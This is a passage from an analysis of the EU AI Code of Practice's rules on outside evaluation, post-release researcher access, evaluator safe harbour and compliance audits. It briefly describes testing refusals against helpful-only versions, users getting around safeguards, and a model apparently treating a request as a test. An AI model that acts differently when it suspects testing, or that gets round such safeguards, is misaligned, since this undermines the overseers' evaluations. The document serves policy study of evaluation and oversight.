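The company also considers adding a tool that lets the model run programs on other computers. The benchmarks test only written answers, so the scores stay the same. But an attacker could now give the model a list of hospitals and have it break into their networks, whereas the October model could only give advice. This is a materially different scenario, and the tool is a known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. The version with the tool therefore needs an outside evaluator, even though it scores lower than the reference on every benchmark.

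Even the version without the tool might not be exempt for every risk. Suppose it can remember a user's earlier conversations, which the October model could not. Memory makes little difference to a cyberattack, but a model that remembers a voter's worries for several weeks may be better at manipulating that voter. The company would still need an outside evaluator for the risk of harmful manipulation.

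### What happens if the reference loses its status?

New evidence can show that a reference was less safe than the company believed. Suppose the company learns on 1 June 2028 that criminals have used the October model in a major cyberattack. This gives the company reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable, so the model is no longer a safe reference for cyber offence.

The company must either find another safe reference for the cheaper model or carry out all the duties it skipped, including outside evaluation. It has six months, until 1 December, to do so.

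Other parts of the Code can require the company to act before the six months are up. A serious incident involving a "similar model" is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report within a reasonable time, and the glossary's definition of similar models includes safe reference models. If the company can no longer determine that the cheaper model's risk is acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. The six-month deadline for the missing tests therefore doesn't entitle the company to keep a dangerous model on the market.

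### References that no outsider has tested

When the European Commission published the chapter, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three meet the condition on history because of their age, regardless of whether an outsider tested them or how well. The AI Office may not have Model Reports for them, because models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

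The other conditions don't fully make up for this. A company only has to lack reasonable grounds to believe that an old model is unsafe, and doesn't need evidence that it is safe. If nobody has tested the model thoroughly, the company may have few such grounds.

The drafters included old models because no model had completed the Code's full risk assessment when the chapter came out, so without this rule no company could have used the exemption at first. The rule matters less as models improve. A company's new flagship model will usually score higher than a model from mid-2025, so companies can use the old models mainly to exempt smaller and cheaper ones.

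Those smaller models still have to match the reference's safeguards. For example, METR's template uses Claude Opus 4 as a sign that a model may have reached the tier for chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic treated that model as a safe reference, it would be relying partly on the model's filters, so a new model with the same abilities but weaker filters would fail the comparison.

### How small increases can add up

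A company could also use the permission for minor increases several times in a row. Suppose an outside team tests model A, which solves 40% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark. The company then releases five more models, each two points better than the one before, and each time treats the increase as minor:

| Model | Score | Increase over the previous model | Increase over model A |
|---|---|---|---|
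| A (tested by outsiders) | 40% | – | – |
| B | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| D | 46% | 2 points | 6 points |
| E | 48% | 2 points | 8 points |
| F | 50% | 2 points | 10 points |

If the company's higher cyber tier starts at 50%, model F reaches it before any outsider has tested a model since A. With a new model every three months, F would come 15 months after A.

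The Code allows this only if model B can be the reference for model C. A reference model released after July 2025 must have "completed" the full risk assessment, and B skipped the outside evaluation. The company could argue that B completed everything the Code required, because the Code itself provides the exemption.

The wording of Appendix 2.2 counts against this reply. If a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that a model with exempted parts has not yet completed it. On this reading, which seems the better one, the company must compare C, D, E and F with A, and it could hardly describe the ten-point increase in model F as minor. But the Code doesn't state this rule directly, and a company could reasonably claim to have read it differently.

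Several other clauses limit the problem even on the company's reading:

- **Measure 4.1:** the company must compare every model with its risk tiers, which don't move when the reference changes. With a safety margin, it would probably have to apply the higher tier before model F.
- **Measures 1.2 and 7.6:** the quick tests between full assessments may reveal the increase, and the company must update its Model Report if the increase materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk.
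- **Measure 7.3:** each Model Report must justify both the choice of reference and the comparison, so the AI Office can trace the chain back to model A.

These clauses make it likely that somebody will notice the increase, but they rely on the company's own measurements. If its staff are poor at eliciting the models' capabilities, every score in the chain may be too low. An outside team might have found that model C already solved half the tasks.

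The Commission's guidelines, as quoted in METR's template, may also help because they treat all later development from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as part of one model's lifecycle. Models B to F could therefore legally count as versions of model A. The company could still compare each version with the next, because the Code's glossary allows comparisons between single versions. But the AI Office would have a good argument for considering the total change since the last full assessment.

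The simplest solution would be for the AI Office to state that companies must compare each version with the latest one that outside evaluators have tested. The Office wouldn't have to amend the Code, because recital (i) already requires Signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with its guidance.

### When the search for an evaluator fails

The second exemption applies, regardless of how safe the model is, if a company fails to appoint adequately qualified independent evaluators "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. This matches the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had proposed, but because it is an example, it isn't a strict minimum.

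The Code doesn't define "early", but a search that leaves a willing evaluator no time to do the work is hardly early. For the release on 5 October 2027, testing must start by 7 September, so a public call of 20 business days would have to open by 10 August, even if the evaluators could start the day after it closed. If the company needs another four weeks to choose evaluators, agree contracts and check their backgrounds, the call has to open by 13 July, almost seven weeks before the company notifies the Commission of the model.

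Prompt notice gives evaluators time to prepare, for example by assembling staff and adapting their tests. A company that chose an evaluator in July but told it only in September could not use the evaluator's being busy to justify going without an outside evaluator.

A company that finds no outside evaluator must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. Suppose its own team gets the model to solve 16 of 50 hacking tasks, and the company's safety margin puts any model that scores above 18 in a higher risk tier. If outside teams usually got earlier models to solve about four more tasks than the company's team did, the company could add four to its score. The resulting score of 20 would put the model in the higher tier, with stronger safeguards.

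The Code doesn't specify how much a company must add, and a company without such a record would have to estimate. The size of the adjustment determines whether a failed search has any consequences for the company. If the company adds almost nothing, it saves the expense of an outside evaluation and can release the model with the same safeguards as before.

The Code also sets no minimum fee or contract terms that a company must offer evaluators. A company could offer too little money, demand that evaluators never publish anything, or reject every applicant as unqualified. But the exemption covers only companies that fail to find an evaluator *despite* their efforts. If qualified evaluators turned down an unreasonable offer, the AI Office could fairly conclude that the company failed because of the offer.

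### Are there enough evaluators?

If evaluators were scarce, providers could more easily qualify for the second exemption in good faith. The available figures suggest that the field is small but far from empty. More than 70 organisations took part in a December 2024 workshop on evaluating general-purpose models, according to the European Commission. The Commission selected 20 organisations for its July 2026 workshop on the requirements for evaluators. Neither figure shows how many organisations are qualified, independent and available when a provider needs them.

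Demand for outside evaluators could grow much faster than supply. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 training operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to narrow the scope to the most advanced models.

Suppose ten providers each release three models a year, and every model needs four outside evaluations, one for each specified risk. If each evaluation occupies one team for 20 business days, and a team works 220 days a year, about 11 teams could do all 120 evaluations. Evaluating 200 models a year would take about 73 teams.

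The first exemption would reduce this number, since many of the 200 models would be well behind the most advanced ones. But a company releasing its first model has no earlier model to use as a reference, and may lack the necessary information about other companies' models. It might need an outside evaluator for a fairly harmless model, while an established competitor could release a more capable one without outside evaluation.

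Qualified evaluators are scarcer for some risks than for others. Many security firms know how to break into computer systems, but few people outside governments have the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear risk. A provider's claim that it couldn't find an evaluator is therefore more believable for nuclear risk than for cyber offence. The provider has to search for each risk separately, because failing to find a nuclear expert doesn't explain why it has no cyber evaluator.

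The AI Office's planned scoring system for evaluators could make the second exemption easier or harder to use. Strict criteria for independence would disqualify some evaluators and so make a failed search more likely. But if the AI Office also told companies which evaluators score well, a company would find it harder to claim that it couldn't find any, because the AI Office could ask whether it had contacted them.

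### What the Code offers smaller companies

The European Commission's list of Signatories includes companies much smaller than Google or Microsoft, such as Pleias and LINAGORA. Even a company with few employees could have a model with systemic risk if investors pay for enough computing power.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", get no exemption of their own from outside evaluation. They may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" to help them meet Appendix 3.5 but doesn't have to. The same arrangement covers the access they must give outside evaluators after release.

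Smaller companies get firmer concessions on internal organisation. Under Measure 8.1, a large company can meet the rules on responsibility by, among other things, having a board committee or other independent body oversee systemic risk and an internal audit function check how the company manages it. In a smaller company, one board member may take the main responsibility for oversight, and the board itself may periodically assess the company's risk management.

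These concessions reduce a small company's staff costs, but they don't help it pay for an outside evaluation. If it invites evaluators and none accept because it can't afford their fees, the second exemption might apply. The AI Office would have to decide whether the company should have asked the Office for help first. The Code doesn't require companies to ask, but one that never did would find it harder to show that it had made a serious effort.

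### What else a company can skip

A similarly safe or safer model frees the company from several duties besides outside evaluation before release:

| Duty | When the company can skip it |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | For each risk where the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | For each risk where the model is similarly safe or safer |
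| Six-monthly update of the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | If the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | If the model is similarly safe or safer; the Measure does not specify for which risks |
| Public summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | If all the company's models are similarly safe or safer |

Measure 10.2 should probably require the model to be similarly safe for every identified risk. Otherwise, a company could withhold the whole summary because its model was no better at hacking than the previous one, even if it was much better at manipulation.

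The company still has to run its own evaluations, determine that the risk is acceptable and write a Model Report. But if it wrongly classifies a model as similarly safe, outsiders lose their guaranteed access before and after release, so they are less likely to discover the mistake. A failed search for an outside evaluator excuses the company only from outside evaluation before release, and outside evaluators must still get access afterwards.

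The AI Office may also learn of an exemption late. If a company uses the delay of 15 business days for its Model Report, the office may not receive the justification for either exemption until three weeks after the model's release.

The public may never learn that a company used an exemption, because the justification goes only to the AI Office. Companies can voluntarily describe how they comply, as OpenAI has done for its work on safety, security and transparency (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But the Code does not require a company to mention in such an account that it released a model without an outside evaluator.

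## What access do outside researchers get after release?

Measure 3.5 requires Signatories to let outsiders test a model while it is on the market, whether or not anyone outside the company tested it before. For each systemic risk, the company must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access, unless the model is similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk. Researchers apply for this access, whereas before release the company commissions the testing.

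Access for outside evaluators is part of post-market monitoring, which runs from a model's release until its retirement. The company uses this monitoring to find out whether it can still consider the risk acceptable and whether it must update its Model Report. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. A company must consider this list but can choose among the methods, whereas it must give outside evaluators access.

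### What the evaluators can test

The company must give evaluators access to three things:

- **The most capable released version:** of all the versions on the market, the one with the greatest capabilities for the risk in question.
- **Its reasoning traces:** the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers, "if available".
- **The version with the fewest safeguards:** the helpful-only version, if the company has one, along with its reasoning traces.

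Evaluators learn most by comparing the public version of a model with the helpful-only version. Suppose an evaluator sends the public version 100 requests for help with a cyberattack and gets useful help with two. The model may be bad at hacking, or it may be refusing. If the helpful-only version gives useful help with 80 of the same requests, the public version is safe only as long as nobody gets past its refusals and filters. The reasoning traces may explain the other 20 failures, for instance by showing that the model lacked a tool or treated the request as a test.

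Reasoning traces seem to count as "available" if they exist and the company can retrieve them, even if it hides them from customers. Evaluators would hardly need a special right to see what every customer can see, and the same Measure mentions hidden reasoning as something companies might monitor because third parties can't see it. A company that hides the traces might still argue that they are not "available".

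The most capable version may differ from risk to risk. If a company sells vetted laboratories a version with fewer biology filters, evaluators of biological risk should probably get that version and evaluators of cyber offence the ordinary one. In its template, METR also applies the duty to each identified risk separately.

The company may provide access through an API (which lets software send requests to a model on the company's servers), on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the model's parameters. Measure 3.5 doesn't mention activations or training data, which evaluation teams can get before release, where appropriate, under Appendix 3.4. An evaluator studying how a model works internally may therefore get less access after release than before.

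Many researchers who study AI want more than this. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that one of their central requests is access to models' parameters and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to the parameters helps prevent misuse, while researchers argue that the limits hamper independent evaluation and make results harder to reproduce. Preventing misuse is a strong reason not to offer public downloads, which the companies can't reverse, but a weaker reason not to let a few vetted researchers work with the parameters on the company's premises, which is one of the forms of access that Measure 3.5 lists.

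### Who gets access

Companies must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures may differ for the three kinds of access, so a company could admit 50 research groups to the public version and only four to the helpful-only version. The Measure doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or how soon after release companies must start accepting applications.

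Evaluators must be independent of the company, but the qualification rules in Appendix 3.5 don't apply to them, so a doctoral student could get access if the company's criteria allow it. The company could also set criteria so demanding that almost nobody meets them, although the AI Office could then object that the criteria are not suitable or that the number of evaluators is not adequate. Rejected applicants can compare their application with the published criteria, but the Measure gives them no right of appeal.

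After release, Measure 3.5 lets the company store or analyse the test results without the evaluators' permission, which it needs before release. It may do so only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers unless the evaluators expressly agree. The Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so this ban may not cover a small separate filter, which a company could perhaps train to block an evaluator's exact questions.

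### Protection from retaliation

Evaluators who test safeguards have to do things that a company's terms of use normally forbid, such as asking for instructions to make a weapon. Without protection, the company could suspend their accounts or sue them. Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

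- **Availability:** they don't intentionally disrupt the model's service, unless the company expressly permits it.
- **User data:** they don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- **Public safety:** they don't deliberately do anything with their access that seriously endangers the public.
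- **Threats:** they don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat.
- **Disclosure:** they follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities responsibly.

The first three conditions cover only intentional acts. If an evaluator runs a hacking test in what it believes is a closed network, and the model reaches a real company's server, the evaluator should keep its protection. It would lose that protection if it had deliberately aimed the model at the server.

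The public safety condition is the hardest to apply to research on weapons. A virologist who gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, and stores the answer securely, is using the access as intended. But a company that disliked the result could claim that obtaining the answer was itself a significant risk. It would be sensible to agree in advance how evaluators may handle dangerous answers.

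The promise protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those who have access under the Measure, so a researcher who finds a serious flaw through an ordinary paid account may have no protection. Because the promise comes from the company, it also can't stop a public prosecutor or a third party from taking action. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, wants future versions of the Code to include "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" and more detailed guidance on outside evaluation both before and after release.

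### The limit on delaying publication

A company's disclosure procedure must state that the company can't delay or block publication of findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. If the hypothetical company that released a model on 5 October 2027 learns on Monday 8 November that an evaluator has found a way past its biology filter, it can delay publication until 20 December, ignoring public holidays. It can use those six weeks to repair the filter and decide whether its Model Report needs an update.

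The company may take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a working attack before the company has repaired the filter would probably qualify. The company is the first to judge whether the exception applies. The exception has no maximum length, so the delay could last for years if a flaw is very hard to repair.

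The evaluator could often avoid the problem by publishing the conclusion without the method. If the evaluator reported that the filter failed in 30 of 100 attempts, the public would learn that the model is less safe than the company claimed, but an attacker would get little help. If the company tried to block that report too, it would struggle to explain how publishing it increases the risk.

### How this differs from evaluation before release

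| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full risk assessment | Find out whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update |
| Timing | Before release, and again if an update requires a new full assessment | While the model is on the market |
| Who chooses the evaluators | The company | The company, from applicants and under published criteria |
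| Who pays | The company provides computing power and other resources, and may pay a fee | The company provides free access; the Code doesn't specify who pays the evaluators' staff |
| Right to publish | Depends largely on the contract; no limit on delays | Protected if the evaluators meet the five conditions; normally a delay of at most 30 business days |
| Effect on the release decision | The company must consider the results but can disagree with them | None on the original decision; the findings may lead to new safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal |

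Researchers who evaluate a model after release have more freedom to publish, but their findings come too late to prevent the release. They may also have to find their own funding, which is easier for a large institute than for a small university group.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for outside researchers before the Code came out. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers at universities, research organisations and research non-profits can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year. OpenAI checks whether the proposal fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant is genuine. It reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks after the review. Someone who applies in early April might wait until late July or August, and OpenAI may have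 released a newer model by then.

Whether $1,000 is enough depends on the test. If one attempt at a long hacking task costs $20, the credits cover one attempt at each of 50 tasks. Giving the model ten attempts at each, as a patient attacker might, would cost $10,000.

Anthropic gives free credits for safety and alignment research through its External Researcher Access Program. The credits cover only publicly available models, so they give no access to a helpful-only version. Anthropic stated in 2025 that it could not offer "any nonpublic or experimental models" through the programme. In 2026, its *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers there.

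OpenAI's programme also lacks the protection that Measure 3.5 requires. Its researchers remain bound by the ordinary usage policy. In the FAQ, OpenAI advises researchers who think their work led to a ban to appeal if they believe the suspension was a mistake. An appeal can restore an account, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from suspending researchers for legitimate testing.

The companies' newer offers are more generous but don't fill these gaps. Axios points out that OpenAI's free access for academics is for people who use AI in mathematics and science, not those who study AI itself. OpenAI also offers outside safety researchers a fellowship with a stipend, computing support and mentoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems. Anthropic offers scientists up to $50,000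 in credits per project, but its Claude Fable models still block professional biology queries because of the potential for misuse. The block is a reasonable precaution for ordinary laboratory work, but it would prevent an evaluator from measuring the model's knowledge of biology.

Going by the published terms, neither company's research access programme meets Measure 3.5 by itself. Both programmes give access to released models, but not to the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies could comply by running a separate, smaller programme for that version, since the Measure allows different terms for each kind of access. They would have to publish the selection criteria, so private agreements with hand-picked evaluators would not be enough.

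OpenAI, at least, can't easily argue that it has no helpful-only version to share. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, notes that the company published test results for helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini alongside those for the release versions. OpenAI also gave outside teams early versions of both models before release. It did the same for GPT-5, and let some of those teams apply their own methods. A company that can manage the security risks of sharing a model with outsiders before release should be able to manage them after release.

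Companies also need a disclosure procedure that meets the Code's terms. Anthropic has set up "multiple mechanisms for receiving reports of potential security vulnerabilities", but such channels satisfy Measure 3.5 only if a company also commits to the limit of 30 business days.

### Learning from how people use a model

Tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how often people use it that way. At the Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented usage analysis as a way to monitor released models. CADE mentions no discussion there of access for outside evaluators. The companies hold the usage data, so outsiders can check such an analysis only if a company lets them.

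Anthropic (2026) ran a pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and a tool sorted the answers into categories. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only the categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that might enable misuse, but the groups were otherwise free to publish findings the company disliked.

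The method can find patterns that no test before release would reveal. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. But a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the researchers can't read the conversations to catch the mistake. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations.

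None of the three studies directly measured any of the four specified risks. However, METR also wants to examine how much AI speeds up research, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of each study, and the company told the researchers what it had changed and why. An evaluator of the safeguards would need to see these categories most, although it makes sense to withhold them from the public.

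## Who checks that a provider keeps to its own Framework?

The provider checks its own compliance. Under the Code, outsiders test what a model can do, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that it followed its Framework. By contrast, EU law requires very large online platforms to have an independent auditor examine their compliance every year. Some researchers want a similar check on AI companies, although the platform audits have had serious problems.

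### Which clause answers which question

Suppose the hypothetical company promises in its Framework that if a model can solve at least half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, only vetted users will get its advanced hacking abilities, and staff will monitor those users in real time. The promise could fail because these safeguards are too weak for such a capable model, because the company doesn't carry them out, or because it underestimates the model and never applies them.

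Someone therefore has to check whether the Framework is adequate, whether the company follows it, and what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues give these tasks to different people:

| Question | Clause | Who checks | Must an outsider take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Framework adequate? | Measures 1.3 and 8.1 | The company, including its internal auditors | No; outside assurance only "as appropriate" |
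| Did the company follow it? | Measure 1.3 | The company | No |
| What can the model do? | Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.5 | The company's evaluators and independent external evaluators | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Do the security measures work? | Appendix 4.5 | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Only if the company lacks the expertise |

The Code thus requires outsiders to measure a model's capabilities but leaves the company to attest to its own compliance. External evaluators are also poorly placed to check compliance themselves. Appendix 3.5 requires them to know the risk and be skilled at testing models, but not to have experience auditing companies. Their access under Appendix 3.4 covers the model, its training data and past test results. It doesn't include records of which users the company has vetted, or interviews with the staff who monitor those users.

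### The company's review of itself

Measure 1.3 calls the company's review a Framework assessment. The company must do one at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the company's adherence to it. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss with a similar model, and a safeguard that has become much less effective.

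The company assesses adequacy by considering whether its processes suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. It assesses adherence by reviewing its departures from the Framework and setting out any measures it needs to stay compliant. If there is a risk of further departures, it must also write a remediation plan.

An honest company could learn a lot from this assessment. But the Measure doesn't specify who in the company carries it out, so the head of research could end up reviewing the research department. The AI Office doesn't automatically receive the result, because Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates. If the company broke a promise but left the Framework unchanged, it would have no update to send, and the AI Office would have to ask for the evidence that the company keeps under Measure 10.1.

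A company that isn't following its Framework can also change the Framework to match what it does. If it promised real-time monitoring but only manages to check its logs once a day, it could rewrite the Framework to require daily checks. An adherence review the following year would find nothing wrong. But the changelog would show the AI Office what had changed and why, and the company would still have to justify the new version as state of the art.

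### Outside assurance "as appropriate"

Commitment 8 gives some protection against self-review by dividing responsibility within the company. The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not run the business activities that produce the risk. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance, a reasoned judgement on whether the company's risk management is adequate.

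Measure 8.1 describes this assurance as "internal and, as appropriate, external". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released by the EU Publications Office on 28 October, is a legal analysis of Commitment 8 that concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the part most in need of clarification. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a legal provision should have a practical effect. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist for the Measure.

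The same methods can be applied to the words on outside assurance:

- **Ordinary meaning:** the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company therefore needs outside assurance when its internal assurance isn't enough, and otherwise doesn't.
- **Context:** in Appendix 3.5 the drafters made outsiders the default and listed the exemptions. They did neither in Measure 8.1, which mentions external assurance providers only "if available".
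- **Purpose:** the words must apply to somebody. A company whose internal auditors know nothing about AI, or have already missed a serious departure, would be an obvious case.

The Measure seems to require outside assurance from some companies but to let each company judge first whether it is one of them. It sets out its detailed arrangements only as a way to be "presumed" compliant, so a company may argue that a different structure works as well.

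A company that hires an outside auditor under Measure 8.1 might still not get an attestation that it complies with its Framework. The assurance concerns the "adequacy" of the company's processes and measures, and it goes to the board or a similar body. An auditor could report that the plan for vetting users is sound without checking whether anyone has vetted them. A careful auditor would probably check both, but the Measure doesn't clearly require it.

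### Outside security reviews

Appendix 4.5 comes closest to requiring an outside check on a company's safeguards. It covers the measures that protect a model from theft and unauthorised access. A company must obtain "independent external validation" that these measures are effective "if internal expertise is inadequate". The Appendix suggests regular outside security reviews for this.

A large developer with a strong security team can therefore skip the reviews. It must still arrange other checks, such as frequent simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws, but its own staff may carry out the attacks. A company may also replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, if it justifies this in the Model Report. Commitment 6, to which the Appendix belongs, doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

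When an outside review takes place, it measures the company's security against a goal the company set for itself under Measure 6.1. The review could establish that a thief would struggle to copy the model, but not whether the company vets the customers who use it.

No clause of the chapter requires an outsider to confirm that a Signatory kept to its Framework. The drafters knew of the option, since their first draft suggested that independent experts might review Frameworks. Such a duty could still arise indirectly, because Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework and the glossary includes governance in the state of the art. If leading companies routinely commissioned outside compliance reviews, the AI Office could argue that a Framework without them was no longer state of the art. That argument would be weak while only a few companies commission such reviews.

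### Following one promise

The hypothetical company's own team got the model to solve 19 of the 50 hacking tasks, but the outside team got it to solve 29, which is above the tier's 25-task threshold. The company accepts the outside result, announces the promised safeguards and releases the model on 5 October 2027, as planned. In January 2028 the vetting team falls behind, and a sales manager starts giving customers access to the advanced hacking abilities before anyone has checked who they are.

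The outside evaluators have finished their work by then. They may have tested the safeguards before release, because Appendix 3.3 makes such tests part of model evaluation. But even if they confirmed in September that the model refused advanced requests from an unvetted account, that wouldn't show how the company handles new accounts in January.

The Model Report would not reveal the problem either. Under Measure 7.3, it describes all the safety mitigations the company has implemented and their limitations, but the company itself wrote that description in October. The company should update the report if the sales manager's shortcut materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, but it will do so only if somebody makes that connection.

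Researchers with access after release might discover the gap by accident, for example by opening an ordinary customer account. But their task is to study the model, and the company gives them access through a separate application process. Security reviewers would be looking for ways someone could steal the model.

An employee might report the shortcut. Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The AI Office could also investigate under its own powers, but it would first need a reason to do so. Otherwise, the first check that has to cover the shortcut is the company's own Framework assessment, which may not happen until October 2028.

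So the outside test shows that the company needs the safeguard, but only the company has to confirm that the safeguard is running. GovAI found a similar gap for biological risk, where outsiders can see little of how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings. It concludes that this makes it harder to tell whether safeguards still work after release.

### The yearly audit of large platforms

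Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with its duties under the Act, which include assessing and mitigating its own systemic risks, such as threats to public health or civic debate.

The audits also cover voluntary commitments. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work for the accounting firm KPMG, mention yearly audits under codes of conduct on hate speech, disinformation and the protection of minors. A platform that joins one of these codes must let an auditor check whether it keeps its commitments, but an AI company that signs the Code of Practice does not have to.

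Article 37(4), which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces, allows three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then describes its corrective measures in an audit implementation report, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains. EU rules for these audits require "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence that the auditor has missed no misstatements.

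| | Platform audit (DSA, Article 37) | Outside evaluation (Code, Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether the platform complies with the law and its commitments | What the model can do, and how well its safeguards resist attack |
| Timing | At least once a year | Before release, unless an exemption applies |
| Result | One of three opinions | Test results, with no prescribed verdict |
| Follow-up | Recommendations and an implementation report | The company explains how the findings informed its decision |
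| Publication | The audit report is public | No duty to publish |

Platform audits under the DSA are meant to provide the kind of check the Code lacks, but the first audits were weakest on systemic risk, the subject closest to the Code. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all nineteen reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked procedure on this subject: whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. They rarely checked whether the safeguard was good enough.

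*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives several reasons why the audits revealed so little. The auditors often took their criteria from the platform. Ernst & Young (EY), for instance, agreed with Facebook's parent company Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the DSA requires a platform to act against users who "frequently" post illegal content, EY cited Facebook's own definition, which starts at seven violations in a year. The large accounting firms also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, even though recommendation algorithms are a major source of the risks.

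Auditors also withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA and points out that an audit should matter most where regulators suspect a breach.

FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, gave conclusions despite an open investigation and was the only auditor to issue negative ones on risk management. According to Albert, FTI found among other things that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. X rejected the recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. The change removed the most critical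 auditor from the process, though changing auditors is legal and can even protect independence.

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms received negative overall assurance reports in the first year, so the audits were not uniformly lenient. This is compatible with Albert's findings, because a platform can fail on a precise duty, such as one on handling complaints, and still pass on a vague one. Auditors seem to do much better when the law gives them something definite to check.

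Outside evaluators under the Code test the model but don't examine the provider's compliance. Platform auditors do examine compliance, though they have done little testing of the algorithms. Copying Article 37 into the Code unchanged would add the missing compliance check, but it would probably also bring in the problem of companies supplying the standard by which auditors judge them.

### The case for outside compliance reviews

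*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent party should regularly assess whether an AI company follows its own framework. It distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which would judge whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

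The main argument is that people follow rules more carefully when they expect someone to check. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees improved their work when they anticipated an audit. An outsider may also notice broken rules that the company has overlooked, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior management. In the hypothetical company, someone on the overworked vetting team might well mention the sales manager's shortcut.

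A review would also inform people who can't see what happens inside the company. The board may know as little about daily vetting as the public does. Competitors would benefit too, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what others have released. If each company could trust that the others were keeping their promises, it would be under less pressure to cut corners.

Anyone with access to the provider's records can do some of this checking easily. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a list of controls, specific actions that a reviewer can confirm. For example, "Only vetted users get advanced hacking abilities" could become "Every account with these abilities has a completed identity check dated before the account was first used". If 5% of these accounts lack such a check, a reviewer who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one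 of them (1 − 0.95^60). Even skilled evaluators could not find the missing checks by testing the model.

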